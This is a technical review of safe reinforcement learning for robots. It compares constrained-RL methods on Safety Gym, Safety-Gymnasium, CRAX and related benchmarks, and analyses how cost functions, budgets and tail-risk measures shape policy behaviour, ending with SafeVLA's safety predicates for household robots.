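Ray and colleagues first trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on the reward alone. Both achieved high returns by taking unsafe actions. The researchers then added a Lagrange multiplier to each algorithm. They also tested CPO, the method from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which computes a new penalty at every update instead of adjusting the previous one.

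Averaged over the 18 tasks with hazards, PPO with a multiplier kept 24% of plain PPO's return and 2.6% of its cost above the budget. TRPO with a multiplier kept 33% of the return and 1.8% of the excess cost. CPO kept 78% of the return, but also 59% of the excess cost. This result contradicted the earlier finding by Achiam and colleagues that CPO enforces constraints better than Lagrangian training. Ray and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to approximation errors in CPO on harder tasks.

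Safety constraints sharply reduced return where hazards were dense. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned 51% of PPO's return at level 1 and 15% at level 2. With Doggo, a robot that must learn to walk as well as avoid hazards, the two Lagrangian methods earned 5% or less, although the unconstrained algorithms learned to walk well. These figures come from three training runs per task with hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues warn against reading them as the best each method can do.

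### Safety-Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on a maintained version of its physics simulator and added two robots, camera input, tasks for several agents and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. One of the hand tasks applies the indicator cost to a joint angle instead of a location on the floor. It assigns a cost of 1 whenever a finger joint bends more than 10 degrees either way, although the joint can physically reach 20.

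The most important addition for later research was a group of velocity tasks, in which a simulated body earns reward for running forward but should stay below a speed limit. Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the robot's speed, but Tetteh and Fleming, who use the same tasks, describe it as an indicator of whether the robot exceeds the limit. The reported costs fit an indicator better, because unconstrained runners accumulate up to 960 over 1,000 steps, which is within the maximum of 1,000 that an indicator allows.

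In Tetteh and Fleming's account, the cost for navigation is the sum of separate indicators instead of a single merged one, so a step with two kinds of violation has a cost of 2.

Ji and colleagues compared 16 algorithms on the new suite. In the velocity tasks, PPO with a multiplier reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45%. Results were worse in navigation. When Doggo had to reach goals at level 2, plain PPO had a return of 42 and a cost of 123. All eight constrained algorithms had returns below 0.3, and seven had a cost of zero. These seven policies satisfy the specification, but they have learned to avoid the hazards without learning to reach the goals.

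### CRAX and its five constraint types

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved this kind of benchmark onto graphics processors, where the simulation runs 25 to 180 times faster than Safety-Gymnasium at its best. The suite has eight tasks with three levels each, and its costs fall into five types:

- Hazard: 1 for contact with a solid obstacle, or a cost that depends on how far the robot has entered a hazard region.
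- Velocity: 1 for exceeding a speed limit.
- Height: a cost that grows as the body rises above a limit, as if under a low ceiling.
- Contact: 1 for each restricted foot that touches the ground.
- Boundary: 1 for being outside the permitted area.

The height cost and part of the hazard cost are therefore no longer simple indicators. For a cylindrical hazard of radius ρ, the step cost is proportional to max(0, 1 − x/ρ), where x is the robot's distance from the centre, so it is highest at the centre and zero at the rim. Square hazards still have a constant cost. In the Pathway task, where a two-legged walker must place its feet between hazards, the cost rises with the square of the depth, and a fall adds a further cost.

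What the cost omits also depends on the task. In Push, only contact between the robot and a hazard counts, so the block the robot pushes can pass through hazards without adding any cost. This cost would be wrong if the block stood for a trolley carrying a patient.

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods with ten runs each and kept the budget of 25. PPO with a multiplier stayed within budget in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but had the highest return among safe methods in only 2. P3O, which raises its penalty when a policy exceeds the budget, had the highest return among safe methods in 8 but stayed within budget in only 71%. The tested version of Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state, stayed within budget in 25%. Sauté RL's theory guarantees that every run stays within budget, but in most of these tasks the trained policies exceeded it even on average.

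A budget also tests a method only if an unconstrained agent would exceed it. On the easiest levels of the Height and Pathway tasks, unconstrained PPO stays within the budget of 25, so a safe result on those levels is not evidence that a method handles constraints.

### What a count of steps rewards

The cost formula itself implies some preferences that a designer may not have intended. Suppose the robot drives in a straight line at v metres per step through a hazard of radius ρ, and passes the centre at a distance b. The part of its path inside the circle has length 2√(ρ² − b²), so with an indicator cost the crossing costs about

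2√(ρ² − b²) / v

Each step inside the hazard costs 1, so doubling the speed halves the total cost, and distance from the centre matters only because a path near the rim is shorter. The table shows the size of these effects for an invented hazard with a radius of 20 centimetres. Its last column uses CRAX's graded cost for cylinders, which is at most 1 per step.

| Path | Steps inside | Indicator cost | Graded cost |
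|---|---|---|---|
| Through the middle, 1 cm per step | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Through the middle, 2 cm per step | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 16 cm from the middle, 1 cm per step | 24 | 24 | about 3 |

With a budget of 25, only the slow crossing exceeds the limit. This may be right for a toxic patch of floor, since exposure depends on time. It is backwards for the wet hospital floor, because a robot that speeds up is more likely to skid.

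The grazing path stays in the outer fifth of the circle. It costs 60% as much as the path through the middle under the indicator, and about 16% as much under the graded cost. Grading by depth therefore favors paths near the edge more strongly when the policy can't avoid a hazard altogether. It doesn't remove the advantage of moving faster, because cost is still summed over steps, and crossing in half as many steps halves the total.

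The indicator is also constant inside the circle, so a robot there receives a cost of 1 at every step until it leaves, whichever direction it moves. It therefore has to learn the way out from the total cost over sequences of steps.

These consequences follow from the formula, which doesn't show whether trained policies exploit them. Ray and colleagues report returns, episode costs and the cost rate over training, none of which distinguishes fast crossings from slow ones or deep crossings from shallow ones. The closest evidence in the later benchmarks is a set of example paths from CRAX. In one episode of Point Goal, unconstrained PPO drives straight through hazards and reaches 33 goals, while a constrained policy drives around most of them and still reaches 31. In an episode of another task, the constrained policy only briefly grazes one hazard. Each path comes from a single episode, and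 Tomilin and colleagues don't measure speed or depth in them.

The reward already favours speed, because a faster robot reaches more goals, so a proper test would have to separate the effect of the cost from that of the reward. One could train the same robot with and without the cost and compare how much it accelerates inside hazards relative to open floor.

### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

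An agent that enters hazards 40 times for one step each has the same episode cost as one that spends 40 consecutive steps in a hazard. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure that distinguishes the two, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps. It takes the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode, which is 1 in the first case and 40 in the second, and averages this over episodes.

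They propose it mainly for judging safety during training, to separate methods that slip occasionally from methods that stay in danger for long periods. It is useful if harm builds up with exposure or if a long violation means the robot has lost control. It is less useful if each contact does damage, since breaking forty vases at forty separate moments would score 1, the same as breaking one. The measure also still favors speed, because a robot that crosses a hazard twice as fast has an unbroken run half as long.

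To use the length of the current run of unsafe steps as a training cost, the designer would have to add memory to the state, as with the carpet rule. Here the memory would be a counter that increases by one at each unsafe step and resets to zero at each safe one.

### The expensive tenth of episodes

The standard comparisons report only the mean episode cost. Tetteh and Fleming also measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes (the CVaR) for five common algorithms on three navigation tasks. They ran the final policy from each training run for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and called a policy tail-safe if its CVaR was within the budget of 25.

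SAC is another standard learning algorithm, and FOCOPS is related to CPO but needs less computation per update. The suffix "-Lag" means the method uses a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
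| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

No policy is tail-safe, and the cost in the worst tenth is between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine rows, the mean cost is also over budget, so an ordinary evaluation would already have revealed the problem.

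An ordinary evaluation would miss CPO's unsafe episodes on PointGoal1, because its mean cost of 19 is within the limit. The ten worst of its 100 episodes average 139 and account for about 1,390 of the total cost of 1,900, so the other ninety average less than 6. The policy also barely does the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three other methods.

Published mean results for the same method can differ a lot. For TRPO-Lag on PointGoal1, Ji and colleagues report a cost of 23 and a return of 19, whereas Tetteh and Fleming report a cost of 47 and a return of 25.7. Ji and colleagues used only 10 evaluation runs per result, and the implementations may differ. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate each policy using its average action instead of sampling actions as in training, which could raise or lower the cost.

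### Four stricter constraints that did not help

A natural response is to tighten the constraint or aim it at the tail. Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 training runs from four families of methods, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1:

- **Feasibility gating.** A learned estimate predicts the worst violation still to come from each state. Where it predicts that the robot can stay safe, the policy maximises reward, and elsewhere it minimises the predicted violation.
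- **Budget as state.** This is the approach of Sauté RL, which they tried with four settings of the budget and penalty.
- **Tail-driven multiplier.** The Lagrange multiplier responds to the most expensive recent episodes instead of the mean. With ten recent episodes, the estimated worst tenth is the single worst one.
- **Tail estimates for each action.** The learner predicts a whole distribution of future cost for each state and action, and penalises the expensive end of it.

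All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. For the two families also tested on PointButton1, the return there stayed near zero and the cost of the worst tenth was between 200 and 420. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with a multiplier near zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far above budget.

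One of Tetteh and Fleming's later runs shows that a robot can give up its task and still spend a long time in danger, even in a nearly empty arena. On PointGoal1 with only two hazards, a policy had a return of −0.4 and stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but its worst ten episodes averaged 116 unsafe steps. The six episodes over budget must therefore have averaged between about 177 and 194. A robot that merely crossed a hazard on its way to a goal would be unlikely to stay in it that long. The robot may have wandered into a hazard and stopped, though the published numbers can't confirm this. The flat indicator cost would do little to correct such behavior.

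Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the cause may instead be that hazards lie where the robot needs to cross, so penalising the hazards also penalises the task, but they say their experiment does not isolate the cause. The runs used one random seed per setting, and only 17 policies on PointGoal1, one of them unconstrained, received the full 100 evaluation episodes. The experiment shows that these methods failed at these settings, but it doesn't prove that no policy could do better.

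### Why running was easier than navigating

The same study found tail-safe policies with good returns on the velocity tasks. Tetteh and Fleming built OQ-SAC for this comparison. It favours actions that might have high reward and low cost while it collects data, and penalises the high-cost tail of the predicted cost distribution when it updates the policy. They trained it on four simulated runners and four navigation tasks, mostly with three seeds, and compared it with SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag.

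| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC worst tenth | SAC-Lag return | SAC-Lag worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

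OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for the first three runners and on four of five seeds for Walker2d, where the fifth seed narrowly missed at 28.3. It was not tail-safe on any navigation task. On PointPush1, its mean cost of 20 was within budget, but its cost in the worst tenth was 204.

The new method doesn't explain the difference. Removing either of its two main components left HalfCheetah and Hopper safe, and SAC-Lag was already safe on Ant and Walker2d. Training with a lower budget than the real one was an even simpler remedy. With a training budget of 10, SAC-Lag was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a return of 1,693, and with a budget of 5, PPO-Lag was tail-safe on Hopper with a return of 1,319. Each of these two results comes from one seed.

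Tetteh and Fleming explain that a method can control the tail when episodes are often both safe and successful. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of those on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointGoal2 the safe episodes had almost no return, and on PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were safe and had a high return. The frequency of such episodes describes the outcome more than it explains it, because a policy that has learned to be safe and successful will produce many of them.

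A more basic reason may be the behavior that the cost penalizes. A running agent can obey a speed limit by slowing down, and the same adjustment works in every episode. A navigating robot has to find its way through a new arrangement of hazards each time, and one unlucky layout can keep it in a hazard for a long time. Ji and colleagues similarly found that performance fluctuates more in tasks with more randomness.

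The study can't separate these explanations because the kind of task and the pattern of costs always changed together. The tail was controlled on every running task and on no navigation task. Tetteh and Fleming tried to vary one factor by changing the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the cost in the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the cost in the worst tenth reached 397. The run with two hazards didn't fit this pattern, since it had almost no return and a worst-tenth cost of 116. No setting was tail-safe, even with a single hazard, and the comparison used only one seed.

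Most of the main results also come from only three seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained their methods with 20 seeds and found that the 95% confidence interval around the mean score extends about 40% either way with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. Small differences between methods in the tail study therefore mean little, but the choice of seeds is much less likely to explain a gap between 0 and 400. The study also used a single cost signal and no camera images, so it doesn't show what happens with several separate budgets or with a robot that has to recognise hazards by sight.

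### Choosing the multiplier

Many of these methods rely on a Lagrange multiplier, so some of their failures might come from a badly chosen one. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with a range of fixed multipliers and plotted return and cost against the multiplier. The results were highly sensitive to its value, and no general rule predicted the best value for a new task. Updating the multiplier automatically during training worked as well as the best fixed value and sometimes better. Spoor and colleagues attribute the improvement to the different course learning takes when the multiplier changes.

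Ji and colleagues report that a high starting value for the multiplier makes early exploration safer but can stop the robot from completing the task, while a low one delays safe behaviour. If the multiplier changes too fast it oscillates, and if it changes too slowly learning suffers. A common remedy is a PID controller, a device from control engineering that responds to the current excess over the budget, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. Spoor and colleagues found that this reduces oscillation but needs careful tuning to give consistently better results.

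The results in CRAX are somewhat more reassuring. Tomilin and colleagues tested many settings and found that the cost stayed close to the budget for most configurations of PPO with a plain or PID-controlled multiplier. On every task where either version exceeded the budget during training, the PID version exceeded it less. These results are consistent with the sensitivity to a fixed multiplier, because an automatic update can correct a poor starting value.

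The return depended much more on ordinary learning settings than on the safety settings. On Point Push, lowering the limit on how much PPO can change the policy in one update raised the return of three safe methods from 25–34 to about 81, above that of FOCOPS. Benchmark rankings of safe methods may therefore reflect how well someone tuned the underlying learner.

Automatic multiplier updates can still go wrong. Tetteh and Fleming tried one in a single run of OQ-SAC on Ant. The return reached 2,715 during training, but the final policy had a return of −628 and a worst-tenth cost of only 6.1. They went back to fixed multipliers, using 20 to 30 for the runners and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation because the two groups' reward scales differ by a factor of about a hundred.

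## The same hazards under different cost functions: AutoCost and later work

Most comparisons on Safety Gym keep the cost function fixed and change the learning algorithm. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) instead changed the cost function and kept the same robot, hazards and two learners (CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier).

AutoCost starts from the observation that both learners still commit some violations after training has converged with a budget of zero. A zero budget should prevent every violation, because costs are non-negative. With a budget of 0.5, the same learners do bring the average episode cost down to about 0.5.

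The measured cost oscillates around the budget, so He and colleagues first tried budgets below zero, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations with a budget of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but it lost a lot of return. When CPO is over budget, it only reduces cost, without optimizing reward, and it is always over a negative budget. PPO with a multiplier did no better with negative budgets than with a budget of zero. A budget of −1 adds only 1 to the gap between cost and budget that drives the multiplier, so the penalty on the policy stays about the same, as He and colleagues explain.

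### Charging for the approach

If the cost stays at zero until the robot enters a hazard, the agent gets no signal that it is approaching one. He et al. therefore tried costs that depend on xₜ, the distance from the robot to the nearest hazard at step t. They also tried a hand-set safety margin around each hazard.

| Cost at step t | CPO | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| max(xₜ₋₁ − xₜ, 0) | no violations, poor return | almost no violations, good return |
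| xₜ₋₁ − xₜ | violations remain | violations remain |
| 1 if xₜ₋₁ − xₜ ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | no violations, very poor return | almost no violations, very poor return |
| Threefold margin | no violations, reduced return | no violations, reduced return |

The cost max(xₜ₋₁ − xₜ, 0) penalises any movement towards a hazard, however distant. Suppose a robot starts 2 metres from the only hazard. Its episode cost is 1 if it passes 1 metre away and 2 if it drives into the middle. Both routes exceed a budget of zero, although only the second is dangerous. CPO and PPO also respond differently to this formula, and He and colleagues conclude that a cost that suits one algorithm can harm another.

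The signed cost xₜ₋₁ − xₜ fails because it can be negative. Without discounting, its terms cancel, so the episode cost is the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot that starts 2 metres from the hazard, drives straight through it and stops 2 metres beyond has an episode cost of zero. With discounting, the credit for leaving is slightly smaller than the cost of approaching, because leaving comes later.

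The benchmark's reward uses the same kind of formula for progress towards the goal. It works there because the designer wants net progress, and a step in the wrong direction does no lasting harm. But leaving a hazard doesn't undo the time spent in it.

Because the indicator of approach uses "≥", a robot that stands still (xₜ₋₁ − xₜ = 0) incurs a cost of 1 at every step, the same as a robot driving at the hazard. Only a robot that moves away from the nearest hazard at every step has zero cost, which makes it hard to reach goals.

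The threefold margin removed all violations with both learners. He and colleagues give no formula for the margin, but the designer needs to know the size of each hazard and the robot's distance from it at every step, which they consider unrealistic.

### Evolving a cost

None of the hand-made formulas gave both learners zero violations and a good return, so He and colleagues searched for one automatically. They kept the original cost c and added a learned part g, which they call an intrinsic cost:

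minimise over g:  J_C(π_g)

where π_g has the highest return with a budget of zero on c + g

J_C is the expected episode cost under the original cost alone. The added cost influences training, but He and colleagues judge the trained agent by the violations the added cost was meant to prevent.

The learned part is a tiny neural network. Its input is eight readings from a simulated lidar, a sensor that detects hazards in different directions. It has one layer of four neurons and a single output, with 41 parameters in total. The search works as follows:

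1. Create 50 networks with random parameters.
2. Train CPO and PPO with a multiplier on each of the 50 costs, and average the two final episode costs.
3. Keep the five networks with the fewest violations. If more than five have none, keep those with the highest return.
4. Create the next generation by adding random noise to the parameters of the survivors or rescaling them, and repeat.

The search took about 54 hours on a machine with two graphics cards. No network in the first generation gave zero violations, but later generations contained more and more that did. He and colleagues chose the zero-violation network with the highest return.

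A map of the chosen cost shows high values next to a hazard as well as inside it, so the trained policy avoids the surroundings too. The cost function's only input is lidar, so it can't account for the robot's speed. Two robots in the same position get the same added cost even if one is about to slide into the hazard and the other has stopped.

He and colleagues found this cost with the Point robot on a goal task with hazards. They then used it unchanged with pillars instead of hazards and with a box to push. Both learners again reached zero violations, as they did with the Car robot. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO with a multiplier reached zero violations while still learning the task. CPO earned almost no reward with Doggo, with or without the added cost. All the tests were in Safety Gym and used five seeds. He and colleagues warn that the cost is tied to that benchmark's features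 and may be too lenient for other learners.

In the abstract, He and colleagues call the return comparable to that of the original learners, but in the results section they acknowledge that the added cost lowers it for both. The return was still much higher than with the threefold margin. When they trained on the learned part of the cost alone, violations fell well below those under the original cost but did not reach zero.

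The network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which keeps the added cost above zero everywhere, so no policy can meet the zero budget. He and colleagues report that neither learner brought the combined cost down to the limit. The multiplier therefore keeps rising, and CPO keeps reducing cost, as under a negative budget. Some of the improvement may come from this constant pressure to reduce cost and some from placing the cost near hazards. The test with a budget of −1 doesn't separate these two effects, because a small cost at each of 1,000 steps can exceed the zero budget by far more than 1.

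### A graded cost described as an indicator

The main text of AutoCost attributes the remaining violations to indicator costs, which are too sparse to learn from. The appendix, however, gives the original cost for hazards as

c = max(0, ρ − x)

where ρ is the hazard's radius and x the distance to its centre. This is the depth of penetration, measured from the rim. Only the pillar tasks use an indicator, with a cost of 1 for contact.

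If the appendix is right, the cost in the hazard tasks was already graded inside each hazard. It fell towards the rim, so the learners could learn the way out from it, and a flat cost inside the hazard can't explain why they failed. The lack of warning outside the hazard could still explain it, because graded and indicator costs are both zero there. The pillar tasks support this explanation, because the original learners also failed there with a true indicator cost, and the added cost also helped.

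The graded cost suggests another explanation for the hazard tasks. For a hazard with a radius of 20 centimetres, a step at the centre has a cost of 0.2 and a step 1 centimetre inside the rim has a cost of 0.01. An average episode cost of 0.5 could therefore mean 50 steps just inside the rim. Each of these shallow violations adds little to the total, so training does little to remove them. If the threefold margin used the same formula with a radius of 60 centimetres, a step on the rim of the real hazard would have a cost of 0.4 instead of zero. A margin could then work by raising the cost of shallow violations, as well as by giving an earlier warning.

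### Too little signal or the wrong target

A cost function can fail because it gives the learner too little information about the right hazard, or because it measures something other than the harm. If the episode cost stays above the budget after long training, the learner may need a denser signal or a better algorithm. If harm still occurs when the episode cost is within budget, improving the learner will only make it satisfy the wrong specification more reliably.

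AutoCost's search can fix only the lack of information. It ranks candidates by the original cost, so the ranking doesn't reward protecting anything the original cost leaves out. In PointGoal1, for example, a policy could get a perfect score even if the robot breaks the vase, which carries no cost.

The hand-made formulas show that a denser signal, though meant to help the learner, can change what the learner is supposed to avoid. The signed cost measures the net change in distance, which a robot can keep at zero while crossing hazards. The indicator of approach penalises standing still.

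### Remembering unsafe states

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for violations during training. The learner's estimates of each action's future cost contain random errors, so when it picks the action with the lowest estimate, it tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated.

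Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the other, so it averages 9. The learner therefore underestimates the cost it will incur. Gao and colleagues compared cost estimates with the actual average over 1,000 episodes for CPO and for a PID-controlled multiplier, and found that both methods consistently underestimated cost.

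Their method, MICE, stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It then adds a cost to new states that resemble them:

cᴵ = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) ), summed over the ten most similar stored states

Here l is the distance between the new state and a stored one, measured in a compressed description of the robot's situation, and ξ is 0.001. Before rescaling, the added cost is √10, or about 3.2, if all ten stored states are identical to the new one. It falls to about 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and to about 0.1 if they are all at a distance of 1.

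A weight β multiplies this added cost. β rises when the learner underestimates future cost and falls when the learner overestimates it. Another factor shrinks β towards zero as training goes on, so the added cost is a temporary aid to learning, whereas AutoCost's stays in place throughout. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, but only for problems small enough to store a separate estimate for every state and action.

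The MICE experiments used six seeds on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, mostly with a budget of 25. During training, MICE exceeded the budget less than the comparison methods did, with a similar or higher return. It also kept to budgets of 15 and 0 on PointGoal1. Replacing the remembered cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the return, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. This is some evidence that where the extra cost is applied matters more than its size, and it also bears on the question AutoCost left open about constant pressure.

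The experiments don't show that underestimation is the main cause, because MICE also makes the cost denser around known hazards. A cleaner test is to correct the estimates without adding any cost. Gao and colleagues tried this by training two estimates and using the higher one. The policies were less safe than with MICE, but that result fits either explanation because the method reduced the underestimation without removing it.

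MICE also depends on the original cost to determine what it stores in memory, so it never stores a harm that carries no cost. The robot normally has to enter a hazard before the method can help it stay away. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data when unsafe experience is too expensive to collect.

### Cost functions written by language models

Language models can write a cost function as program code from a description of the task. Wang and colleagues, who formalised the cost design problem, built a system called E²CFD that does this. The model receives the task, the safety requirement and the original code, and writes several candidate cost functions. The system adds these to some imperfect candidates written by people. A program checks the syntax, and a person rejects candidates that contradict the requirement. The system then trains a policy briefly on each remaining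 candidate, scores the results and combines the candidates in proportion to their scores. The model starts the next round from this combination.

The finished cost goes into the reward as a penalty, so there is no budget. The test used one Safety Gym task with hazards in fixed positions, three seeds and one million training steps. Ordinary PPO reached the goal in every episode, with 0.22 hazard entries per episode. E²CFD also reached the goal every time and had no hazard entries, but took 1.6 times as long to train. Evaluating candidates earlier in training cut the training time to 1.08 times that of PPO, but resulted in 0.023 hazard entries per episode.

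The language model also writes the score that ranks the candidates, so a single misinterpretation can affect both the cost and its test. With a different score, also written by the model, the policy reached the goal in only 87% of episodes and entered hazards 0.013 times per episode. The hazards are also fixed, so a cost that works well in that arena may not be useful in a new layout.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model where a robot must learn from recordings that contain almost no violations. If an operator stops the robot just before each collision, the last recorded state looks safe. The robot was moving too fast to stop on its own, so that state is outside the feasible set, but nothing in the data shows this.

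The PROCO system prompts the model to write code for an indicator cost that is slightly stricter than the stated rule. It then tests the code, which should flag every one of up to 100 unsafe examples and between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings. If the code fails either test, the model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times.

In one task, the rule was to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards. The model's first version used exactly that distance and flagged 2% of the safe data. Its second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and the final version used 0.45 metres. The system chose the margin based on the share of safe data it flagged, not on the robot's stopping distance. That share depends on where the robot drove during recording, so the same hazard could get a different margin with different recordings.

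In a task with a speed limit, the written rule was correct from the start, but the recordings were an imperfect measure of whether the robot followed it. They contain the speed at the end of each step, and the robot may have moved faster during the step. A margin of 5% below the limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe examples and a margin of 10% caught 99, so the model increased the margin to 15%.

PROCO also learns to predict the robot's next state, and uses the predictions to generate unsafe examples and estimate the worst future violation. Xue and colleagues added it to three existing methods for learning from recordings and tested each on 17 tasks with three seeds. Costs are scaled so that a policy with a cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

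| Method | Average return, without → with PROCO | Average cost | Safe tasks out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 → 0.19 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 → 0.11 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 → 0.14 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 |

Safety improves greatly, but the return falls by half or more. Part of the lost return came from unsafe behaviour, so a safe policy could not have kept all of it. But FISOR with PROCO has a return between −0.03 and 0.03 on five of its 15 safe tasks, so some of these policies are safe mainly because they do very little. Safety also fell when Xue and colleagues left out the request for a stricter rule or the tests on data, so the first code a model writes is not a dependable specification.

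### Image scores as an early warning

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether a model that compares images with text can warn a driving policy before a collision. They used CLIP, an existing model that scores how well an image matches a description, such as a car about to hit a barrier. They added a small bonus to the reward based on the scores for good driving, and they included the average score for dangerous driving when updating the Lagrange multiplier. The cost stayed the same, and the policy did not receive the images as input.

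The budget was 25, and Tetteh and Fleming called an episode catastrophic if its cost exceeded 100. The table shows results for PPO with a multiplier, both with and without the image scores, in the MetaDrive driving simulator and in a task where a car must reach a goal.

| Setting | Runs per method | Catastrophic without scores | Catastrophic with scores | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
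| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Car reaching a goal | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

Results improved only in the Hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map. The size of the improvement is uncertain because two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 8.2 points. Some of the improvement may also come from policies driving less. With the image scores, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without them. On a separate race track, none of 1,000 test episodes completed even one stage of the route, and each method's average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance its policies drove.

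The danger score had practically no effect on the multiplier. On the race track, it tightened the budget of 25 by about 0.001. A larger weight would not have made the score work as a warning, because the update averages it over whole episodes. That average is the same whether the score rises before or after a collision, so even a perfect danger signal could only shift the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming also checked whether the scores change before a collision on the race track. They compared scores from the 40 steps before contact with scores from other steps, using AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen step before contact has a higher score than a randomly chosen other step. An AUC of 0.5 means no difference. All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497, and they conclude that the scores give no advance warning.

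That conclusion is sound for the danger score, which should rise before a collision but fell. It is less secure for the good-driving score, which fell before collisions, as it should. After adjustment for differences between episodes, this score's AUC was between 0.322 and 0.465, so it may give a weak warning that a test for rising scores would miss. Tetteh and Fleming didn't measure the timing of the scores on MetaDrive, where the improvement occurred.

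## Five safety predicates for a household robot: SafeVLA

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in everyday language and outputs a robot's next movement. Developers usually train one to imitate recordings of a robot doing tasks, and some then improve it with reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks. Neither kind of training measures the damage done along the way. SafeVLA, by Zhang and colleagues, adds a cost built from five predicates. The simulator tracks where every object is, so the cost can be computed without recognising anything in an image, although the policy still has to act on what its cameras show.

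### The robot, its tasks and its budget

Zhang and colleagues start from SPOC, a VLA trained on millions of frames of expert runs in simulated houses. The robot has two cameras, one facing the direction of travel and the other its arm. At each step it chooses one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 centimetres, turning by 6 or 30 degrees, moving the arm, picking something up or ending the episode. The network uses up to 100 steps of history, which gives it some of the memory that trajectory-level predicates require.

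The tasks belong to Safety-CHORES, a benchmark that the same researchers built on the AI2-THOR home simulator. In Safety-ObjNav the robot searches several rooms for an object, in Safety-PickUp it picks up an object in view, and in Safety-Fetch it does both. An episode lasts at most 600 steps. Each task's test set contains 171 to 200 episodes, in houses that don't appear in training.

Zhang and colleagues first state the strict requirement that every run have zero cost. They consider this infeasible to solve directly, so they limit the average episode cost instead and train with a Lagrange multiplier. They set each task's limit at 20% of the average cost under FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same kind of base model for task success alone.

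### The five predicates

| Predicate | Violation | Steps needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides or gets stuck in a confined space | one |
| Blind spot | The robot hits an object it saw earlier but cannot see now | several |
| Fragile collection | While handling one object, the robot disturbs others close by | several |
| Critical point | The robot makes a precariously placed object fall, perhaps by bumping its support | several |
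| Dangerous equipment | The robot interacts with a hazardous object, such as a gas canister | one |

Blind spot, fragile collection and critical point are trajectory-level predicates, because each links an outcome to something earlier in the run. Dangerous equipment is a state-action predicate, so a violation can be detected from a single step, as can a collision in a tight corner.

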